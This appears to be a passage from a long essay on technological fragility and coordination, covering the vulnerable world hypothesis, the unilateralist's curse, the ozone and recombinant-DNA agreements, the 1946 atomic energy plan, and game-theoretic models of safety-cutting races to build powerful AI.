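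Manheim suggests that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He acknowledges that this assumes people keep choosing efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, growth doesn't make resources so abundant that resilience becomes easy, and some weaknesses stay hidden. For collapse, societies must also be unable to return to simpler methods, and failures must spread or happen together. Computer networks are a partial counterexample, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail.

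Firms, however, spend less on reliability than society would want, because a firm that fails can lose no more than everything it has, even if its failure damages many others. A society that coordinated well could correct this through rules or shared spending. But Manheim also warns that moderate spending on reliability may backfire. If failures become rare but still possible, people build more on top of the system between failures, and the next one does more damage.

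In *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000), the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon asks whether societies can keep up with the problems they create. He uses "ingenuity" to mean practical ideas for solving technical and social problems. Societies need more of these ideas as the world becomes more crowded, connected and fast-moving, but the supply may not keep pace because science takes time and political quarrels block reform. He calls any shortfall the ingenuity gap.

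Better collective decision-making should increase the supply of ingenuity, especially the social ingenuity that produces workable institutions. If people then use the extra ingenuity to build more complicated systems, they will also need more of it. Nobody has a good unit for measuring ingenuity, so the idea is more useful for explaining how a society's supply could fall behind its need than for showing that this has happened.

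### Prepared for the wrong shock

The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle showed in 1999 that good design can create fragility, an idea they called highly optimized tolerance. One of their models was a forest on a grid, where a spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. A designer who knows where sparks usually land can place firebreaks to save as many trees as possible. This forest withstands ordinary sparks very well but is extremely sensitive to unusual ones and to flaws in the design.

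A simpler forest shows why. Suppose 100 trees stand in a row, with enough money for nine firebreaks. Evenly spaced firebreaks make ten blocks of ten trees, so any spark burns ten. Now suppose that 99 per cent of sparks land among the first 45 trees. The designer can divide those into nine blocks of five and leave the other 55 trees as one block. The average loss falls from 10 trees to 5.5. But if the weather changes and half of the sparks land among the other 55 trees, the average loss rises to 30, three times the loss with even spacing.

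Forecasting methods work best on well-defined questions about the near future, as 80,000 Hours noted. A society that trusts such forecasts could remove spare capacity that seems to do nothing, and then face a shock that nobody had thought to ask about. A careful planner would therefore keep some spare capacity, even if that made results slightly worse in normal years.

Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, are more hopeful. They compare a group's ability to pool information to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps against a gust of wind or a stumble without anyone having to predict either. In one experiment, a team found ten weather balloons scattered across the United States in under nine hours by using social media and rewarding people for recruiting helpers. Pooling information this way makes a group more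 adaptable without tuning a system to expected shocks. But finding balloons is much easier than running a country after its power grid fails, and Yang and Sandberg acknowledge that most research on collective intelligence deals with routine tasks.

### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* proposes that the urn contains at least one black ball.

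More exactly, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from carrying out terrible crimes, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy everything. Devastation here means killing at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is lower than the one for existential risk. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false.

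Bostrom describes several kinds of black ball, and coordination helps with some more than others. One kind makes mass destruction easy. If anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, a tiny number of murderous people could ruin a civilisation that otherwise cooperated well. He guesses that halving the number of such people would cut this risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Another kind gives a powerful state an incentive to strike first, and a third gives millions of people an incentive to do small harmful things that add up, as in a much worse version of global warming. Reliable agreements would help a great deal with the last two kinds.

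Coordination would not help with a hidden danger, because everyone would agree to go ahead. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Scientists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom considers it lucky that the lithium calculation was the one they got wrong. Better checking might catch such an error, but that benefit would come from better knowledge rather than coordination.

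Bostrom defines technology broadly enough to include institutional designs and ways of organising people. A powerful new method of collective decision-making is therefore also a ball from his urn of inventions.

If each invention has the same chance p of being ruinous, and each draw is independent, then the chance of at least one ruinous invention among n is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each invention has a 0.1 per cent chance of being ruinous. A society that makes 100 inventions then has a 9.5 per cent chance of making at least one that is ruinous. If better decisions raise the number to 150 in the same period, the chance rises to 13.9 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real risk per invention. If it were 0.01 per cent, the two chances would be 1.0 and 1.5 per cent, and if it were 1 per cent, they would be 63 and 78 per cent.

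The calculation also assumes that people learn nothing about an invention before they make it. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which give clues to their colour. He also imagines strings between some of them, so that drawing one pulls out others. A society that judged the clues well could leave some balls undrawn, which would lower p even as n rose.

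The most important omission is the protection that new technologies also give against old ones, as rapid vaccines would against engineered viruses. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) makes this point about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether instructions count as a recipe for ruin depends on existing defences and on the order in which inventions arrive.

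Suppose that half of the inventions that would otherwise be ruinous arrive after a defence against them. If each invention then carries a 0.05 per cent chance of ruin, the total chance over 100 inventions is 4.9 per cent. If a faster society makes 150 inventions, and this raises the share of dangerous ones that meet an existing defence to 70 per cent, the total chance falls to 4.4 per cent, making the faster society slightly safer. It breaks even with the slower society when that share is about two-thirds.

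The urn metaphor gives no reason to believe that every danger probably has at least one antidote, though some enthusiasts for technological progress argue this. Nielsen thinks some recipes for ruin may be extremely hard to defend against, no matter what else people have invented, and gives easily made self-replicating machines as a possible example. Bostrom also allows that a vulnerability may stay open permanently, though it may close if a defence arrives.

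In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's remedies carry obvious dangers, since they include much stronger global governance and, to guard against the weapons that are easiest to make, constant surveillance of everyone. Bostrom says that he leaves out most of the arguments against these remedies, and that a full judgement would have to include them.

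### Pace and total amount

The expected number of accidents depends mainly on how many risky systems people run and for how long. The pace at which people add them also matters, because operators need time to learn. When the Three Mile Island accident happened, the industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 of those came from reactors the size of the one that failed. If the industry had built large reactors more slowly, it would have had more time to find their faults before running many of them.

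Tainter's falling returns, Manheim's formula and Carlson and Doyle's forests all depend on how complex or finely tuned a system is, regardless of how quickly it became so. Homer-Dixon's gap depends on speed, because it opens when problems grow faster than the ability to solve them. Manheim adds that software flaws can survive through many versions. By the time someone finds one, people may be four or five steps past the last safe design and unable to return to it. Faster development would take them even further from it.

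In the simplest version of the urn, risk depends only on the total number of inventions. Making 150 inventions carries a 13.9 per cent risk whether it takes fifty years or a hundred. A faster society faces more of that risk this century, but its eventual risk is higher only if it makes more inventions in total, which depends on whether people would eventually invent everything possible at any pace. Pace also matters when defences are included. Better decisions shorten the dangerous gap between a weapon and its defence if they bring both forward in the same proportion, but lengthen it if they bring only the weapon forward.

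## How better decisions reduce risk

A warning helps only if people act on it. When a danger crosses borders, governments usually have to notice it, agree that it is real, agree on a response, and then keep to it. Failure at any step can waste good work at the others.

Suppose a group of governments succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each of the first three steps, but only 20 per cent of the time at the last, keeping agreements. It then deals with about 15 per cent of the dangers it meets. Perfecting the first three steps would raise this to only 20 per cent, while keeping agreements 60 per cent of the time would raise it to about 44 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the possibility that success at one step may make the next easier. But the example shows why a better forecasting tool might do little for a society that can't keep its agreements.

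### From a warning to an agreement

People sometimes create a danger without noticing. Beckstead and Ord describe an example in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014). In 2001, Australian researchers altered mousepox, a virus that doesn't normally kill mice. The altered virus killed 60 per cent of them, even mice with immunity to the original, though the researchers had not meant to make it deadlier. Forecasting might help prevent such accidents, especially if laboratories had to ask outside specialists what could go wrong before starting an experiment, but somebody would first have to think to ask about the particular danger.

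People may also see a possible danger and disagree about whether it matters. Scientists have altered H5N1, a bird flu, so that it spreads through the air between ferrets. Supporters said this research would help with vaccines and with spotting dangerous strains in the wild. Opponents replied that laboratories take too long to collect and sequence wild samples, and that a mutation's effect in one strain may not carry over to another. Health agencies could test part of the supporters' claim by recording how often such results changed what they did, and people with no stake in the research could judge the record. The chance of a catastrophic escape is harder to settle because there is so little data.

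Governments that agree about a danger can still disagree about who should pay to reduce it. Beckstead and Ord call the reduction of existential risk a global public good, so everyone benefits whether or not they contributed. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and is worth $5 billion to each of twenty countries. No country will pay for it alone, but if all twenty split the cost equally, each pays $0.5 billion for a $5 billion benefit. Skilled negotiators can find a way to divide the cost that everyone accepts. They also need to communicate quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and Washington and Moscow set up a hotline afterwards.

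Each of the twenty countries would do better still if it let the other nineteen pay. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and his co-authors distinguish this kind of failure from failures caused by a lack of information. In their example, the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. The players already know everything about the game, so understanding it better would not help. But if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other does best by cooperating.

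A promise is binding only if something enforces it, such as a fine for cheating or a step that makes cheating impossible. Forecasting tools don't provide that enforcement. Monitoring helps, because nobody can punish a breach they haven't detected, but someone must also be willing to impose the punishment.

### War as a failed bargain

The political scientist James Fearon used the same distinction to explain war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two rational governments should prefer to agree in advance on roughly what the war would have decided. Fearon set out to explain why they sometimes fight anyway.

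In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, and both prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and the costs of war to A and B are c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, then both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between:

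p − c_A and p + c_B

In the example, these limits are 30 and 70 per cent. But if each side is certain it would win, each demands at least $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

Two states that disagree about who is likely to win a war can't both be right, so they would gain by comparing what they know. Fearon's first explanation for war is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it boasted of its strength, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that his country would not tolerate military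 measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight, because Russia would have had a reason to say the same thing if it were bluffing.

According to the political scientist Robert Powell (2006), a state that is unsure about its rival also faces a trade-off, because offering more makes war less likely but means accepting a worse deal. Cleverer analysts on each side would help only a little, since they would still lack the other side's secrets. An inspector whom both sides trusted might help more. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes cryptographic methods that let the owner of information share it for one narrow purpose and keep the rest private. Its examples are medical research and contact tracing, and applying the methods to military secrets would be much harder.

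Fearon's second explanation is that states may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose the two states now divide $100 every year for ten years, and a war in the first year would settle the division for all ten. Each has an even chance of winning now, but from the second year A would win nine times in ten. If B fights at once, it can expect $480, which is half of $1,000 minus the $20 cost of war. An even split every year would give each state $500. But after the first year A will be strong enough to demand nearly everything, and B could then expect only about $70 over the remaining nine years. Even if A gives B the whole $100 in the first year, peace is worth only $170 to B. So B attacks, although both states know they would do better with an even split.

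Neither side in this example lacks information, and Fearon notes that preventive wars happen partly because the two states agree about relative power. A better forecast of the coming shift might therefore make war more likely. Drescher half-remembered a theory that conflicts can get worse when countries know either too much or too little about each other, though she couldn't find the source. Fearon's argument describes one way that too much knowledge could have this effect.

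The speed effect may also weaken the coordination effect, because a society that invents faster may cause larger and more sudden shifts in military strength, which make promises harder to believe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's account to a race for very powerful AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. One remedy is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength, much as European states that gained territory once compensated the other powers. Negotiators could arrange this more easily for land than for knowledge.

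### When any one actor can go ahead

One person's bad idea can be enough to cause a disaster. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, thinking they could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have done the same thing as Austin.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives this case as a historical example of the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many actors can take a risky step alone, the most optimistic actor decides for all, so someone takes the step too often. This happens even if every actor is unbiased and cares only about the common good, because some will still overestimate the step's value while others underestimate it, and the highest estimate determines whether someone takes it.

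Suppose ten laboratories know how to make a virus more dangerous, and publishing the method would be a mistake. The chance that at least one publishes follows the same formula as for the urn of inventions, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is now the number of laboratories and p is each one's independent chance of deciding to publish. If p is 5 per cent, the chance that at least one publishes is 40 per cent. If better individual judgement lowers p to 1 per cent, that chance falls to 9.6 per cent. But if p stays at 5 per cent and the laboratories hold a binding majority vote, at least six must make the mistake for the method to be published, and the chance of that is about three in a million. To do as well without a vote, each laboratory would have to make the mistake only about once in 3.6 million decisions.

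In this model, changing how a group combines its judgements reduces risk much more than improving the judgements themselves. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though it wouldn't correct that person's own mistakes. Actors who can't communicate can also protect themselves by being more cautious. In one version from Bostrom and colleagues, the true values of projects vary as much as people's errors in estimating them. Each of two actors should then go ahead only if they estimate a project's value at more than 0.54 times the typical error, and each of four only if they estimate it at more than the typical error.

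The vote looks so reliable because the calculation assumes that the laboratories err independently. In practice they read the same journals and may use the same forecasting tool. Suppose that a flawed study misleads all ten laboratories 2 per cent of the time, and that independent errors bring each laboratory's total error rate to 5 per cent. If each decides alone, the chance of a wrong publication falls from 40 to 28 per cent, because more of the errors happen together. But the vote now fails 2 per cent of the time, about 7,000 times as often as before.

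Adding voters can't fix a mistake that they all share. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups of problem-solvers combine their answers, estimates that if the correlation between errors is 0.1, the vote share of a thousand-member committee is only about as stable as that of ten independent voters. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that unanimous approval can be weak evidence when voters' errors are more closely correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. A popular decision tool could therefore improve every user's judgement and still make their votes less protective by making their errors more correlated.

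The vote must also bind everyone. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a geoengineering project, a deliberate change to the planet's climate, when one of them intends to go ahead whatever the result. The other four gain little by deferring to a vote that the fifth will ignore. A vote among only those able to carry out a project may also include too many optimists, because people who thought it was a bad idea may never have developed the means to do it.

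A similar problem arises when every member of a group can block a decision. If ten states must all ratify a good treaty, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 40 per cent chance of failing. Requiring unanimity therefore increases risk when the decision is whether to adopt a safety treaty, but reduces it when the decision is whether to start a risky project.

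Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions deal with much of the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where nobody has built those later checks. Fast invention would keep producing new technologies, so people would have to build the checks faster too.

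### The ozone treaties

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. The layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised research and cooperation but required no cuts.

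Two months later three British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. No model had predicted this. An American satellite had recorded similar values, but NASA's processing system had flagged them as probable errors. In September 1987 two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss. Later amendments required countries to phase out CFCs entirely, with a 1996 deadline for rich countries.

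To deal with free riders, the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined and gave developing countries more time. From the early 1990s, a fund paid for much of their conversion to other chemicals. Every UN member state eventually joined. According to the scientific assessment UN agencies published in January 2023, countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the controlled substances. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

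Monitoring helped keep the agreement working. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising when they should have been falling. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then dropped sharply.

Cheap substitutes for CFCs only partly explain this success, because the agreement, or the expectation of one, helped create them. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed it when regulation looked likely. Common interests probably mattered more. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would prevent so many cancers that it was worth the cost to the United States even if no other country acted. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, therefore had little reason to cheat. Good science and well-designed rules brought the agreement sooner and made it wider,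 but the problem was unusually easy.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried the group most.

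Researchers appear to have observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart under precautions matched to its estimated risk. For some experiments this meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested the danger was smaller than many had feared.

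Bostrom and colleagues treat the pause as an example of a group that escaped the unilateralist's curse by creating a new way to decide together. Any one laboratory could have gone ahead, but the group replaced dozens of separate judgements with a single procedure. The scientists also deserve credit for noticing a possible danger in their own work. Armstrong thinks later flu researchers did worse at this.

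But the scientists also gave up little by pausing. The pause lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments and affected a small community whose members mostly knew one another. Government agencies paid for much of their work and could withhold grants. Many of the scientists also wanted to avoid stricter rules from politicians, and they and their staff would have been the first people exposed to any danger. No disaster followed, but the danger seems to have been small, so this doesn't show that the precautions prevented one. The agreement also didn't restrain people outside the open scientific community. In the same period, the Soviet Union was setting up a large secret programme to use the new biology for weapons.

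### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

In March 1946 an American committee proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Inspectors could then have spotted cheating more easily, because any national uranium mine would have been a breach, whatever its purpose.

The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones first, then setting up controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report that largely followed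 the American plan. But the plan could not work without Soviet agreement, which never came. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

Fearon's commitment problem describes this failure well, because whichever side moved first would have had to trust the other. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspection while the United States still had the only bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before it could check what anyone else was building. Even after disarming, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb. Historians still disagree about whether either government wanted a deal on terms the other could have accepted.

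Better forecasting might have helped on the American side. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and Conant had advised in 1944 that a capable rival could catch up in three or four years, which was about right. If American leaders had all expected their monopoly to end so soon, they might have offered more to avoid an arms race. But Stalin already had a bomb programme, and an agreement would still have required him to let inspectors into a closed country. No substitute offered the same military power, and each government saw an advantage in having the bomb.

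This is discouraging, because nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large factories, should be relatively easy to control. Beckstead and Ord expect engineered viruses to be much harder to control, since the knowledge and equipment needed to make them are modest by comparison.

### When cooperation does harm

Better coordination also helps people who cooperate against everyone else. As Drescher reports, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* accepts that cooperation can enable collusion, cartels and bribes, which all depend on trust between the parties. In 2006 the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed research on cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average. Cartels whose organisations could adjust to changing conditions tended to survive longer, which suggests that fixing prices takes many of the same skills as maintaining an ozone treaty.

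*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of their paper, illustrates the same problem with the example of a cartel of mafia bosses. Society may be safer if each boss is ready to walk out whenever he sees fit. Governments can encourage this. Many competition authorities, for example, offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses. But people who build general tools can't easily weaken trust within cartels while strengthening it between governments.

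The skills that help people cooperate can also help them harm others. Someone who understands what others want can find their weaknesses, someone who knows how trust works can deceive more convincingly, and someone who can make a binding promise can also make a binding threat. Dafoe and his co-authors reply that gains in cooperative skill add up, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train keep roughly the same chances against each other. They also point out that some threats are useful, such as the threat of a fine for breaking a law.

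This reply works best when both sides improve at about the same rate. It is less convincing about destructive power, where it relies on deterrence and the claim that leaders with nuclear weapons have become much more careful about attacking one another. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Mutual threats may prevent war for decades and still lead to catastrophe if deterrence fails once.

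Strong coordination can also stop people from doing good things that most of their contemporaries oppose. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress, and lists people who acted against the majority or the authorities, such as Harriet Tubman and the medical reformer Ignaz Semmelweis. Bostrom and colleagues take the objection seriously in their 2016 paper, which discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong.

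They reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. The 2013 version adds that bold innovation may have been one large bet on science that happened to succeed. That is possible, but a similar explanation could excuse almost any track record. Their suggestion to widen the vote is more useful, since the American public might have backed Ellsberg even if his colleagues did not. A comment on the forum post suggests "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", so that people keep forming their own views but pool them before taking important actions. This would also keep their errors more independent, which voting depends on.

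This answer doesn't fully address a worry of Robin Hanson's, because some ideas can only be tested by acting on them. Hanson has asked on his blog why so many countries regulate technologies such as nuclear power in similar ways, when a country with looser rules might have gained an advantage. He suggests that elites around the world talk to one another and want one another's approval, so they settle on the same policies without a treaty. If he is right, the world may already be more coordinated than it looks, and it may have lost some experiments that would show when a shared policy is mistaken. A world authority strong enough to prevent every dangerous experiment would increase that loss, because nobody outside it could show that it was wrong.

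Narrow agreements carry less of this risk. Those who wrote the rules on recombinant DNA could loosen them because researchers kept working and collecting evidence. The Montreal Protocol restricted specific chemicals and left countries free to try different replacements. It also allowed exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers until manufacturers had developed alternatives.

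## What happens when rivals or groups with harmful aims decide better

Suppose two rival laboratories are trying to build the same dangerous machine. One consultant teaches each of them a better way to choose experiments, and both finish sooner. Another gives them a way to inspect each other's work, and they agree to wait until they have tested the machine properly. Both consultants improved collective decision-making, but the first sped up the race by improving decisions inside each laboratory, while the second restrained it by improving decisions between them.

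Economists and political scientists have built models of such races. Most assume that nobody wants a disaster, so they show how much danger rivalry alone can create.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe one of the simplest. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, though the model also fits other races with a large advantage for whoever arrives first. Each team has a random level of capability, c, between 0 and some maximum, µ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is:

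score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its machine works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never finish, so their precautions make no difference.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

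Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, since the rival's machine would have been just as safe. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

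s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and the winner has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

Both teams cut safety by the same amount, so the more capable one still wins, as it would have if both had been careful. The same is true when teams know more about capabilities. Before learning who was ahead, every team would therefore gain from a binding agreement to take full precautions, but without one, each team has a reason to cut safety.

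If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', the weaker ones take more risk. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), or complete safety if that value is above 1. A weak team rarely wins, so it seldom suffers from its own lack of precautions.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by the enmity, again up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.3, which would make winning worth about 0.3. Losing to the leader is worth 0.5 × 0.6, also 0.3, so the second team has no reason to try. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut its precautions and win.

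The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, but adding teams usually does. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. The best of many teams is then rarely weak, so it rarely takes chances. With a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. A later model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, supports the usual pattern. In that model, splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources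 towards speed.

How better decisions within teams affect risk depends on which teams improve. Suppose two teams have known capabilities of 1.6 and 1.0, and an enmity of 1. The gap is 0.6, so the leader accepts a 40 per cent risk. If a planning tool adds 0.4 to both capabilities, the gap and the risk stay the same. If it raises both by a quarter, the gap widens to 0.75 and the risk falls to 25 per cent. But if only the weaker team uses the tool and gains 0.4, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the risk doubles to 80 per cent. A mediator who halved the original enmity would lower the risk more than any of these changes, because the leader could then choose complete safety.

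Better decisions within rival groups don't always make a race more reckless. However, the model leaves out how long the race takes. If both teams improve equally, the modeled risk stays the same, even though in reality both would finish sooner and outsiders would have less time to prepare.

### Knowing how close the rival is

The table includes the best-known result of *Racing to the Precipice*, which is that knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger. Teams that know nothing about capabilities are the safest, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

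It is less obvious why public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. When teams know only their own capability, a dangerous winner has to be a weak team that faced another weak team. When they also know each other's capabilities, any two teams of similar strength will race hard, including two strong ones. Close races are more common than races between two weak teams. If two teams' capabilities are random, both fall in the bottom tenth of the range 1 per cent of the time, but they fall within a tenth of the range of each other 19 per cent of the time.

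Even in this model, public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk is 56 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent if they also know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

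The original model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and m is how decisive the race is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20.

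Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly settles the race. In the case they plot, this happens once m, which measures how decisive a lead is, passes about 6. In less decisive races, a slightly weaker state gains little by cutting its precautions, so two states that discover they are close cut them less sharply. States that discover they are far apart still feel less pressure to cut them. The conclusion of Armstrong and colleagues about private and public knowledge therefore depends heavily on their assumption that luck plays no part in the race. Their other conclusion still held, since not knowing one's own capability was never more dangerous than knowing it.

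If better forecasting shows researchers which approach will work, their effort leads more reliably to success. This makes the race more decisive, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the Americans were spending heavily and working in secret. The United States had also entered the war by then, so better estimates were not the only cause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests that certainty about what an AI breakthrough requires might likewise encourage a confident leader to race.

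Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 of these missiles and the Soviets had 4. Accurate information would have removed much of the reason to hurry, and might have done the same when the Americans feared a German bomb. But when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, everyone could see that the two countries were close, and the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built its nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its rivals.

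These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because nobody measured how much safety each government gave up. A failed satellite launch also endangers far fewer people than a missile race.

### When the weaker side is desperate

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that close races are not always the most dangerous. In their model, states can either deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the weaker state is far behind, the weaker state waits unless it catches up. But a weaker state that hates its rival and isn't too far behind may gamble on a technology it doesn't understand. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the state no longer needs to gamble.

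This changes the advice about whom to help. In the simpler model, a planning tool that only the weaker team adopts makes the race more dangerous, but in this one it could make the race safer if the weaker side was already desperate. Anyone deciding whom to help would have to know how hostile the two sides are and how far apart, and both are hard to measure from outside. The model also includes risk compensation, so making a technology safer can lead states to use a riskier version of it.

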